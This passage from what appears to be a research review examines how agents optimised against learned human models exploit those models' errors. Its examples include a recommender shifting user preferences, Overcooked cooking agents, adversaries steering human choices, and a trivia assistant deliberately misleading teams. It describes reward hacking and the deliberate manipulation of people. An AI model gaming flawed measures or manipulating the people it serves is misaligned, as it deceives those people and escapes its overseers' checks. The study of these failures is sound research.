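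With people, ordinary interaction can cause the shift. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulated user learns to reply to the conversation histories in its training data, and an assistant that changes during training produces different histories. Recordings of skilled work also contain few mistakes, so a model trained on them learns little about what follows from one, as Qu and colleagues note for logs of competent driving.

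Unfamiliar situations don't always cause errors that an agent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against existing game-playing agents in a robot simulator. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Blockers that moved randomly or stayed motionless won less than 1 percent of the time, although the runner had not trained against anything like them. A blocker trained against that runner won 86 percent of its games without ever standing up. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. The comparison with an impact penalty is loose, because the runner wasn't a model of a person and the game rewarded the blocker directly for beating it.

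But the blocker found the runner's weakness without access to its internal workings, and it was rewarded only for winning. An agent can likewise exploit a model's error without knowing about it. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on AI alignment, describes the agent as "neutrally optimizing" a flawed measure.

### Errors that build up over time

Errors also accumulate over a long rollout, as in the earlier example of the hour-long prediction. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a limit on the total error for an assistant that talks to a simulated user:

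|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) · δ_i

The sum runs over the conversation's turns, from i = 0 to H − 1. J_real is the assistant's expected total reward with real people, J_sim is its expected total reward with the simulated user, and R_max is the largest reward possible in one turn. The simulator's error at turn i, δ_i, is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible response. It is 0 for a perfect simulator and 2 for one that never responds as a person would. If a nurse turns left half the time and the model's estimate is 52.5 percent, δ is 0.05.

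The factor H − i is the number of rewards that a wrong response can change, which falls from ten at the first of ten turns to one at the last. With H = 10 and δ = 0.05 at every turn, the gap can reach 0.05 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) R_max = 2.75 R_max, when the most the assistant could earn is 10 R_max. Doubling the conversation to 20 turns nearly quadruples the limit, to 10.5 R_max.

The real gap may be far smaller, since some errors cancel and others don't affect the reward. The proof only requires that the summed quantity has a maximum at each step, so the same limit would apply to a count of displaced objects. If an impact penalty compares a rollout in which the robot acts with one in which it is idle, each rollout has its own limit, and in the worst case the two errors add.

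δ depends on the agent's policy as well as the simulator, because Wang and colleagues define it as an average over the situations that the policy produces with real people. A value measured before training can therefore be wrong once the policy has changed. In their example, an assistant suggests a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject the edit, but an overly agreeable simulator accepts it and praises the assistant. This fault adds little to δ while the assistant seldom suggests such edits. But the simulator's approval increases the assistant's reward, so training makes the edits more frequent and δ rises. If δ rose from 0.05 to 0.2 at every turn, the bound for ten turns would be 11 R_max, which is more than the total reward the assistant could receive, so it would no longer guarantee anything.

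### More search and better models

A more capable agent can compare more plans, and some of those it finds will have better actual results as well as higher predicted scores. Qu and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that as their planner samples more candidates, its choice approaches the plan with the highest predicted score. In the limit, that plan falls short of the truly best plan by at most the sum of the model's errors on the two plans. More search therefore helps the planner find plans with high predicted scores, but it doesn't correct wrong scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward grew steadily as optimization became stronger.

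If the errors are normally distributed, the gap grows slowly with the number of plans, because very large errors are extremely rare. In the ward example, going from 10 plans to 1,000 roughly doubles the understatement, from 1.5 to 3.2, and it would take about a million plans to bring the lowest prediction close to zero. If the human model were usually accurate but occasionally wrong by a huge amount, a long search could find much larger errors.

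The problem shrinks in proportion to the model's errors. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the lowest of 1,000 predictions is about 3.4, almost the same as the lowest of 10 with the original model. So in this example, searching through 100 times as many predictions cancels out the benefit of halving the model's error. More data can also help. When Janner and colleagues trained models on larger datasets, the error started lower and rose more slowly as the policy moved away from the training data. Retraining on new human feedback helps too, but according to the survey, each further round helps less.

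Smith and Winkler recommended correcting the estimates instead. The decision-maker combines each estimate with the value they expected before the analysis, giving less weight to less accurate estimates. On the ward, this could pull the unusual plan's prediction of 2.5 back toward 5 while barely changing the predictions for routine plans, and the robot would then choose a routine plan. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. The hospital would need to know how wrong its model tends to be about nurses in situations it has never recorded.

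## Has a penalty with a learned human baseline been tested?

One published experiment comes close, although it involves a recommender instead of a hospital robot. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained software that picks items for a user's feed and penalized it for changing the user's preferences. The baseline was how those preferences would have changed with a random feed, as estimated by a model learned from past behavior. The users were simulated with rules the researchers had written, so they could check the model's estimates against the truth. The model missed much of the impact of recommenders trained without the penalty, but the recommender trained with the penalty didn't exploit these errors.

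### The recommender experiment

Carroll and colleagues represented each user's preferences, and each item, as a direction on a circle. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite. At every step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one, with items closer to their preferences more likely to be picked. The user's preferences then tend to shift toward ones that are easier to satisfy with the feed they expect, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users start at around 130 degrees, and with a random feed most drift toward 80 degrees. But users near 270 degrees choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage, so a recommender trained only for long-term engagement drives users there.

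A feed has to contain something, so the recommender has no obvious way of doing nothing. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have compared its users with people who could see and weigh all the available content, but nobody can collect data on such people. They used a random recommender as an approximation and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. Because the comparison runs from the user's first recommendation, this is a version of the initial inaction baseline. The impact is

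Σ_t (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^rnd)

where x_t is the item the user picks at step t, u_t is the user's preferences at that step, and u_t^rnd is what those preferences would have been with the random feed. Suppose the recommender has moved a user to 270 degrees, and the user picks an item there. The user's engagement is 1. With a random feed, the same user would be at 80 degrees and would have an engagement of about −0.98 with that item, so this step adds 1.98 to the impact.

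A second penalty of the same form used the user's initial preferences as its baseline. The reward gave equal weight to engagement under current, natural and initial preferences. Apart from a constant factor, this equals ordinary engagement minus a third of each penalty.

The human model was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The researchers trained it on 7,500 of 10,000 recorded sequences of ten recommendations each. The data included only what the recommender had offered and what the user had picked. To estimate the baseline, the model first infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices, then predicts how a random feed would have changed those preferences. Because no recording shows the same user with two different recommenders, the researchers trained the second step by having the model reconstruct the recorded sequences from its own estimates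 of the users' initial preferences.

Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the penalties. Some trained directly on the artificial users and others on the learned model. The researchers scored each recommender twice, once with exact knowledge of the users' rules (oracle evaluation) and once with the learned model (estimated evaluation).

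### True and estimated impact

Carroll and colleagues list engagement under current preferences and under natural preferences separately. The impact figures below are the first minus the second, which is our calculation and does not appear in their paper.

| Recommender | Trained on | True impact | Impact estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Artificial users | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 8.23 | 5.01 |
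| Penalty | Artificial users | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Penalty | Learned model | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The model underestimated the first recommender's impact by 59 percent and the second's by 39 percent. Its estimate for the most disruptive recommender was slightly below 3.70, the true impact of a much milder recommender that considered only the next step's engagement.

The two recommenders without a penalty gained nothing from a low impact estimate, so they had no incentive to favor the model's errors. This was therefore not model exploitation, but an agent with a penalty could exploit errors of this kind.

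Most of the error came from the baseline. For the recommender in the second row, the model estimated engagement under current preferences at 6.49, close to the true value of 6.40. But it estimated engagement under natural preferences at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. In the notation of the hospital example, e(a) is 0.09 and e(∅) is 3.31, so the measured impact is 8.23 + 0.09 − 3.31 = 5.01. In the first row, the baseline accounts for about three fifths of the error.

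When Carroll and colleagues tested the model's baseline predictions separately, they found them somewhat less accurate than its other predictions. They suggest two likely reasons: the model has to work from an estimate of the user's initial preferences, and it has to predict the effects of a recommender that isn't in its data. The recommender may also influence that estimate, because the model infers initial preferences from choices the user made after the recommender had begun to affect them. If the recommender quickly pushes users toward 270 degrees, the model may conclude that they started closer to 270 than they did, and then predict a baseline that is also too close. The figures fit this explanation. For the first recommender, the model estimated engagement under initial preferences at 1.28, but the true value was −0.08. An initial inaction baseline is supposed to be out of the agent's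 reach because it starts from a fixed state, but here the model could not observe that state.

For the recommender trained on the learned model with the penalty, the estimate was slightly too high, at 1.37 instead of 1.05. One explanation for the small error is that exploiting the model would have lowered the recommender's estimated reward. Summed over the three kinds of engagement in the reward, the model's score for the unpenalized recommender in the second row was 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36. But its score for the penalized one was 15.15, close to the true score of 15.52. An agent that copied the unpenalized recommender would have lost about 8 points under the model. An error of just over 3 points was enough to change the robot's choice in the hospital example, but an error of nearly 4 was not enough here. The penalty may also have kept the recommender in situations that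 the model's data covered well, since much of that data came from feeds close to random.

There is one faint sign that training favors the model's errors, as the argument predicts. The penalized recommender trained on the model had a higher true impact than the one trained on the artificial users (1.05 against 0.71) but a lower estimated impact (1.37 against 1.54). These differences are small, and another training run might reverse them. The standard errors, all below 0.1 for the underlying figures, measure variation between simulated sequences, not between training runs.

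The model correctly scored both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, which is probably the comparison a designer would need most. Carroll and colleagues emphasize that it ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it scored the penalized recommender trained on the model slightly above the one trained on the artificial users, when the true order was the reverse.

### Limits of the experiment

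The recommender could choose among only six mixes of items, which limited its chances of finding unusual ways to fool the model. It also had a small network and was trained only briefly. A stronger optimizer with more options might have found errors that this one missed.

The human model was also trained on favorable data. In half of the recorded sequences, the recommender showed the random feed's mix 80 percent of the time, so about 40 percent of all recommendations matched the baseline exactly. In the other half, the recommender picked at random from 72 narrower mixes. Few hospitals would let a robot act at random half the time to collect similar data.

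Carroll and colleagues also gave the model the rule by which users choose items, given their preferences. They argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because preferences can't be inferred from choices without knowing how the two are related. With a somewhat inaccurate rule, the model still predicted preferences nearly as well as exact inference with the true rules, but larger inaccuracies made the results worse. A wrong rule also made the model worse at predicting choices, which could help developers notice the error, because they can check those predictions on real data.

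No real people took part, and with real people the true impacts couldn't be calculated, because preferences can't be observed directly. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for example through people's beliefs about the world, and think a model might need much more varied data to capture this. They also designed the artificial users so that the system would benefit from manipulating them, which may not be true of every real feed.

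### Baselines in other experiments

The main experiments with impact penalties did not need to forecast realistic human behavior. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of their sushi restaurant and left the problem of computing the baseline without such a model to future work. In a follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping later tasks achievable, but only those that would have been achievable by default. The method identifies those tasks by running a second, imaginary agent that follows a baseline policy from the start. The paper takes this policy as given and uses the sushi diner again to test for interference. Its proof that the method avoids interference covers only deterministic environments, in which a diner would do the same thing every time.

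The same paper recommends the initial inaction baseline over the stepwise one. With the stepwise baseline, an agent has no reason to prevent a delayed effect once it has incurred the penalty for it, as in the example of the car and the pedestrian. When people are present, the initial inaction baseline also requires a longer prediction of what they would have done.

A different penalty, called attainable utility preservation, charges an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can be randomly generated. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compared the value of an action for each goal with the value of doing nothing:

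Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect for goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Two of the five small grid worlds contained a person. In one, the agent had to avoid bumping into the person, who paced back and forth. In the other, the agent had to leave alone a pallet that was moving toward the person. Most of the agents planned with perfect models, but one learned its Q-values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes.

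That agent had a learned baseline with a person in it, in a minimal sense, because its values for doing nothing reflected the person's pacing. But the pacing followed a simple pattern, and the agent could try doing nothing as often as it liked in the same tiny world. The agent failed a test in which it was supposed to leave its off switch alone, because its comparison rule looked only one step ahead. In an example from Turner and colleagues, such a rule gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, while a comparison with being shut down would give 250 with their settings.

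Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much larger test world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. To measure an agent's side effects, they copy the starting state and run it forward without the agent. Because some cells appear at random, they average over 1,000 states from each run. This works because the whole world is a program that they can copy, and version 1.0 has no tasks with other agents.

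Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a penalty based on learned Q-values. They spent one million steps training a network to estimate the Q-values, froze it, and then trained the agent against the resulting penalty for another 3.9 million. In a task with randomly appearing cells, the agent caused 39 percent of the side effects of an agent without the penalty and earned 111 percent of its reward. In another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. The penalty therefore still reduced side effects after long training against a frozen, imperfect estimate. Side effects tended to be higher with more complex auxiliary goals, whose values were harder to learn. The experiment provides no evidence about predictions of people, since Turner and colleagues state that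 they neither assume nor model another agent.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a penalty with a learned human baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* has the closest set-up. Its agent learns the values it needs for a stepwise inaction baseline, and some of its grid worlds contain a person trapped in a vat. But the person never moves, so the agent has no human behavior to predict.

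Other recent experiments include some of the parts needed for such a test. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) trains an assistant to help one user in a grid world where a bystander has their own goal. The paper uses rollouts to estimate the bystander's control over events, but only after training, so the assistant is never penalized for reducing it. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender against a learned user model, but uses that model to provide the engagement reward rather than an impact baseline.

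*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a side-effect penalty to language-model agents that do each other favors at the expense of an absent team. When the favors were designed as traps, the penalty reduced the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, partly because the agents granted fewer favors. The penalty targets a particular harm among software agents, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts of human behavior.

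There has been little progress in the wider literature either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the usual baseline as the agent taking no action, and its examples date from 2017 to 2020. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) names only one work, besides that of Carroll and colleagues, that learns from data how preferences change, and that work deals mainly with influences other than the recommendations. In a footnote to their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel assume that the agent does not tamper with its own world model to cheat on the penalty. The review does not test tampering or the less extreme case of exploiting an existing error.

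### The missing experiment

A direct test could use a simulated hospital ward whose nurses follow rules known to the researchers but not to the robot. The nurses would have to react to the robot, and the recordings used to train the human model would have to omit some of those reactions. The researchers would then train one robot with a penalty based on that model and another with a penalty based on the nurses' true rules, and compare them at the same level of task reward.

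Researchers would track both true and measured impact throughout training. If the robot were exploiting the model, its true impact should rise while its measured impact stayed low, and the gap should widen with longer training or a larger choice of plans. To separate exploitation from ordinary prediction error, they would also use the learned model to score the robot trained with the true rules. If the model understated both robots' impact equally, optimization would not be the cause. A larger understatement for the robot trained against the model would be evidence of exploitation if it appeared in repeated training runs.

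The researchers could use the same ward to test which design choices matter. They could switch between the stepwise and initial inaction baselines, replace an interactive human model with an open-loop one, or add recordings of blocked corridors. These changes would help show whether the robot was matching a wrong prediction, relying on a reaction the model failed to predict, or relying on a repair that never happened.

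A test with real people would be harder, but moved equipment is at least easier to observe than changed preferences. Researchers could divide recordings from a real ward into two sets and fit a separate model to each. The robot would train against one model, and the other would be kept out of training and used as a proxy human, standing in for real people in the test. The models might share the same gaps, so agreement between them would not prove that the robot's impact was small. A company that runs a feed could go further by giving a random feed to a randomly chosen group of users and measuring how people's behavior changes, on average, without its recommender.

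A simulated test, at least, could take little compute. Carroll and colleagues trained each of their recommenders in less than half an hour on a laptop.

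## What happens when agents optimize against learned human models in games and lab tasks?

When an agent trains with a learned human model, the model's errors lower the agent's score once it is paired with real people or a different model. Such agents still often do better than agents that trained only with copies of themselves. Most of the evidence comes from a cooking game in which no agent had an impact penalty, so it shows how the errors affect an agent's main task, not its measured impact. In some laboratory tasks, strategies that an agent found against a human model also worked on people, because the model had captured a real human weakness.

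### A cloned cook and a proxy human

In *Overcooked*, two cooks share a kitchen and score points together for every soup they serve. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for their 2019 study. Each soup takes three onions and 20 time steps to cook, and earns 20 points when a cook brings it to the serving counter on a dish. A game lasts 400 time steps. The five kitchens call for different kinds of coordination. The cooks easily collide in Cramped Room, while in Forced Coordination they stand in separate rooms and neither can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

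The researchers randomly split their recordings of human games in half and fitted a model to each half by behavior cloning. The agent trained with one clone as its partner and was tested with the other, which served as a proxy for a human. The researchers trained several models on each half and picked a pair in which the proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner, because a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies.

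The researchers tested several agents with the proxy human. Some had learned by self-play, playing with copies of themselves, and another had trained with the clone. For comparison, the researchers also trained an agent with the proxy human. This agent and the clone-trained one had the same training method and test partner, so any difference in their performance comes from the differences between the two human models.

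The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even the clone playing in the agent's place. The clone-trained agent did much better than the self-play agents but still fell short of the reference. Training with the human model therefore helped overall, even though the model's errors lowered the agent's score.

This gap doesn't show that the agent exploited the clone, because an agent that gained nothing from the clone's errors would also lose points by preparing for the wrong partner. To detect exploitation, researchers would have to check whether the agent's score with the clone rose during training while its score with the proxy human stayed flat or fell. Carroll and colleagues expected exploitation, writing that cloned models are prone to "distributional shift that reinforcement learning will exploit", but they offered this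 as a reason to build better models, not as a measured result.

The errors did the most damage to an agent that planned ahead. In two of the kitchens, the researchers could run a planner that used a model of its partner to search for near-optimal moves. The planner did well with an exact model of the proxy human. When it planned with the clone but played with the proxy human, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The researchers had made every player deterministic to keep the search manageable, so a wrong prediction could repeat indefinitely. The clone-trained agent had learned with a partner that sometimes acted at random, which probably protected it from such loops.

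Training with the clone also had a side effect unrelated to the clone's errors. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start learned to let the clone collect the points alone. A real person would probably also have done all the work, at least for a while. Carroll and colleagues prevented this by starting with self-play and phasing in the clone.

### The same agents with people

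Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent beat the two types that had trained without human data in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The results by kitchen followed the quality of the clone fairly closely:

- In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where the clone was good, teams with the clone-trained agent even outscored pairs of humans.
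- In Asymmetric Advantages, the result depended on the starting position. From one side, the agent's team again outscored pairs of humans, but from the other, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner.
- In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, and the agent trained with it had no clear advantage.

The clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play agents was smaller with people than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapted to the agents, which a fixed clone can't do. For example, self-play agents in Cramped Room kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone was in the way, and people learned to step aside. Such adjustments helped the self-play agents more because the clone-trained agent needed less accommodation.

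The researchers also left out games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently because those players wanted to see where it would fail. With those games included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out is reasonable when measuring game scores, but a model of the ward would have to predict such behavior, because some hospital visitors will probably also step in front of a robot to see what it does.

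### A clone that looked accurate

Human models can do well on a standard accuracy test and still be poor training partners. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained human models to play in many *Overcooked* kitchens. Their "human" was a simulation, so they could compare each model directly with the player it was meant to imitate. They recorded the simulated human playing one game in each of 40 kitchens and used half of the data for training.

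An ordinary clone trained on this data never served a soup when paired with itself in the five test kitchens, yet its prediction error on held-out data was almost the same as that of much better models. The simulated human, like real players, spent more than half of its time steps waiting, and the clone achieved its low error mostly by overestimating the probability of waiting. When paired with the simulated human, an agent trained with this clone did worse than a self-play agent trained without human data.

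To address this problem, Yang and colleagues first trained a network through self-play and then fine-tuned it on the human data, so it only had to learn from the data how people differ from near-perfect play. The resulting models completed the task, and agents trained with them scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins.

A model cloned from nurses' behavior could fail in the same way. If drip stands stay where they are in nearly every recorded minute, a model that always predicts no movement will look very accurate. But it will miss every time a blocked corridor forces nurses to move the stands, which is when the robot has an impact.

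Yang and colleagues also expect agents to exploit a human model's biases by exploring situations that don't arise when two people play together. As in the 2019 study, they argue for this but don't measure it. The experiment shows that a bad human model makes the agent worse, but not whether the cause is exploitation or ordinary prediction error.

### Training with varied partners

If one cloned partner is too narrow, an agent can train with many partners instead. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this without recording any human play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: a beginner that moved at random, a half-trained player and an expert. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96. Separate training gave the agents different habits, such as which way to walk around a counter, and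 the saved versions added different levels of skill.

Strouse and colleagues compared this agent with one trained with a clone of human players. Their agent scored higher when paired with a proxy human model, even though only the clone-trained agent had practiced with a model of that kind. Their agent also scored higher with 114 real people, who preferred it as a partner. The clone-trained agent again scored higher than one trained by plain self-play.

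When the new agent had trained with experts alone, its team with the proxy human delivered an average of 4.7 soups per game. Including beginners and half-trained players in the training pool raised the average to 10.6. Deliveries also rose with the number of self-play agents in the pool, from 8.4 with 4 agents to 10.6 with 32, and then leveled off.

Strouse and colleagues had five recorded games per kitchen, compared with roughly 16 in the 2019 study, and they used half of their own games for the proxy human. This put the clone at a slight disadvantage, and one fitted to more data might have been a better partner.

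Later results with people were more mixed. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model that represents each partner's style as a short list of numbers. New numbers produce a new partner, so the agent can practice with styles that lie between those in the data. The model can learn from recordings of people, games between artificial agents, or both. Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and the harder Multi-strategy Counter. In the harder kitchen, players can make either onion or tomato soup, and one wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives average team scores for six of the agents.

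| Partners during training | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Varied self-play agents (method of Strouse and colleagues) | 26 | 34 |
| Self-play agents trained to differ more | 76 | 64 |
| Partners generated from those more varied agents | 81 | 88 |
| Cloned human model | 54 | 85 |
| Partners generated from human data | 60 | 78 |
| Partners generated from both sources | 91 | 93 |

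In the harder kitchen, generated partners raised the score from 64 to 88 without any human data. The agent trained with a simple clone scored 85, higher than every agent trained directly with a population of artificial partners. The best agent scored 93, but its lead over the clone-trained agent was not statistically significant. In Counter Circuit, however, the clone-trained agent scored far below the best one.

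Strouse and colleagues' method did much worse in Liang and colleagues' study than in the original study. Liang and colleagues used only 8 separately trained agents instead of 32, which may explain part of the difference. Whichever implementation is fairer, the scores don't support a general claim that agents work better with people when trained without human data.

Liang and colleagues also warn that a clone-trained agent can easily exploit the proxy-human test, because the proxy human is a clone too. They therefore relied on real players to judge methods that use human data. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with partners from both sources did no better than the clone-trained agent when each played with a proxy human, but with people it led by 91 to 54. Two clones fitted to different recordings can share faults, such as always playing in an average style, and an agent that relies on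 those faults will pass the test.

This is probably the clearest sign in the *Overcooked* studies that an agent's apparent skill depended on errors in a human model. But the better agent had also trained with a much wider range of partners, so it may have done better because it had learned more about cooperation.

Generated partners are also limited by the population they are generated from. One of the artificial populations never used tomatoes in the harder kitchen. The partners generated from it didn't either, and the resulting agent scored only 35 with people.

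Training with varied partners solves only part of the problem for an impact penalty. An agent can learn to cook with fast and slow partners without knowing which it will meet, because it can adjust as it plays. But a baseline requires a specific prediction of what the nurses on this ward would have done. If some simulated nurses clear the corridor every morning and others never do, the designer still has to decide how many displaced drip stands to put in the baseline. Disagreement among the simulated nurses could at least be a sign that the prediction may be unreliable, which is the idea behind ensembles.

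### When the simulated driver changes

Another approach is to build assumptions about human goals into the model. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of human model in a simulated driving task. A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. Another driver is behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. To make good progress, the robot has to move into the left lane in front of the other driver, who will slow down to make room.

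One model was a black box, a neural network that predicted the driver's movements from recent events and the robot's plan. The other was a structured model that assumed the driver tries to avoid collisions, stay in lane, make progress and drive smoothly, and learned only how much weight the driver gives each aim. The drivers were simulated too, so the researchers could change their behavior and see which model coped better.

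With the original driver, the structured model quickly led the robot to merge in front, while the black-box model led it to wait for the other car to pass. In the training data, the robot drove at constant speed near the driver and affected the driver's behavior only mildly, and the black-box model failed to predict the stronger reaction to a merge. Collecting new data with the robot's current strategy didn't help, because the robot never tried the merge and never recorded the reaction. The black-box model matched the structured one only when the researchers added data from a robot already using the best strategy.

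In that failure, the model's error made a good plan look bad, which is the reverse of exploitation. Such errors can last a long time in an agent that learns from its own experience. A robot whose ward model overestimates the impact of a harmless route avoids that route, so it collects no evidence to correct the model. If the model instead underestimates the impact of a harmful route, the robot will probably take it and collect data on the damage.

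Swamy and colleagues also tested the models with drivers who behaved differently from the one in training. Some had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when another car came close behind, and one aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot. Both models still worked when the change was small. Larger changes produced inputs unfamiliar to the black-box model, so it predicted poorly and the robot's reward fell. The structured model generally transferred better. The robot earned more with the slower drivers than with the original one because merging in front of them was easier.

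But the structured model's advantage came partly from luck. In a related test with the aggressive driver, it predicted that the driver would slow down more than he did. Because the robot planned only a few steps ahead, a correct prediction would have led it not to merge. The wrong prediction made it merge, which produced a better result over the longer run. The black-box model led to a worse result even with plenty of data, and Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the planner's short horizon, not to worse predictions.

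A useful error of this kind would do harm in an impact baseline. The agent earns the same reward for the merge whether the prediction behind it was right or wrong, but an impact penalty is calculated from the prediction. High task reward is therefore weak evidence that a human model is good enough to supply a baseline.

### Strategies that also work on people

An agent can also find a strategy in simulation that works on people because the human model is accurate. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) looked for such strategies in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier events, to predict their choices. They froze this network and trained a second agent, the adversary, to steer the network's choices toward a chosen target. They then tested the adversary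 on new people.

In one task, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one of the squares. It decided before each choice which squares would carry a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. Typically, it rewarded the target square until a person had settled on it, then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose it. When someone tended to switch back after trying the other square once without a reward, the adversary placed a reward there just after they had left it.

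In another task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it didn't see how anyone responded. It placed more of the rare symbols near the end, when people in the original data had made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people couldn't just stay alert for a short stretch.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could give any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible as the trustee and another to equalize the two players' total earnings. The first repaid generously early on to gain trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

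| Task | People in the training data | People tested | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Key pressing | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment, selfish trustee | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned significantly more than one that repaid at random |
| Investment, fair trustee | 232 | 155 | Earnings were significantly more equal than with random repayments |

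The adversaries had never practiced with a person, so their success shows that the models had captured real regularities in human choice. Further simulations suggest that the adversaries exploited weaknesses that not every learner shares. When Dezfouli and colleagues used the adversary trained for people against a standard learning algorithm in the two-squares task, it got the algorithm to choose the target only 55 percent of the time. An adversary trained against that algorithm reached 73 percent.

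The human models probably worked well here because the tasks were simple. People had few options, and the training data covered many of the situations that an adversary could create. The researchers also used small networks to limit errors in unfamiliar situations, but they acknowledge that a strategy relying on such situations might fail on people.

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested a similar idea with groups. Twenty-five teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant, without knowing that it was working against them. The assistant used a model of how the team's trust changes to decide when to give a wrong answer. Both versions of the model, one based on psychological theory and the other learned from data, let the assistant harm the teams' performance. But people gave its answers less weight as its mistakes accumulated, so a strategy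 that exploits trust may become less effective over time.

In both studies, the designers rewarded the agent for manipulating or harming people. The results show that a learned model can contain enough information for an agent to do this, but not that an agent with an ordinary task would discover such a strategy. People who want to detect covert steering can study the same kind of model. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, analyzes how reward schedules steer choices, using networks with only four hidden units, which are easier to interpret than the usual ones. It also proposes a way to audit systems for such steering.

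### Exploiting the model or exploiting the person

Suppose the hospital robot finds that simulated nurses clear the corridor whenever it beeps twice. If real nurses ignore the beeping, the robot was exploiting an error in the model, and its strategy will fail on the ward. If real nurses also clear the corridor, the model was right and the robot is exploiting the nurses. The simulation looks the same in both cases, so only a test with people can distinguish them.

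A strategy can also exploit both real human tendencies and the model's errors. In the two-squares task, the adversary made the human model choose the target 76.4 percent of the time, 26.4 percentage points above an even split. With real people it gained 20 points, about three quarters as much. The missing quarter roughly indicates how much the strategy may have depended on the model's errors, although Dezfouli and colleagues note that the people they tested may have differed from those in the training data. By contrast, the *Overcooked* planner lost nearly all of its gain when its partner changed from the clone to the proxy human.

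The two problems need different remedies. Better data or a more cautious agent can reduce model exploitation, but a more accurate model may make it easier for the agent to exploit people. If a strategy fails on the ward, the designer should improve the model, but if a manipulative strategy succeeds, the designer has to change what the agent is rewarded or penalized for. Developers who train chat assistants with simulated users face the same choice.

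Even a test with people can mislead if it measures only the result of the task. Liang and colleagues note that people can make up for an agent's faults by doing the work themselves, so they also asked players how frustrating and how adaptable each agent was. Strouse and colleagues found that people delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with one trained in a group of artificial agents, but clearly preferred the clone-trained one. On a ward, a count of completed deliveries would leave out the extra steps nurses take to work around a robot, which are part of its impact.

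Model exploitation is also harder to notice in an impact penalty than in a game. An *Overcooked* agent that relies on a false prediction serves fewer soups, which is easy to measure, but a robot that benefits from a wrong prediction about drip stands still delivers its medicines on time, so its task performance doesn't reveal the error.

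## Do language-model assistants overfit to the simulated users they are trained with?

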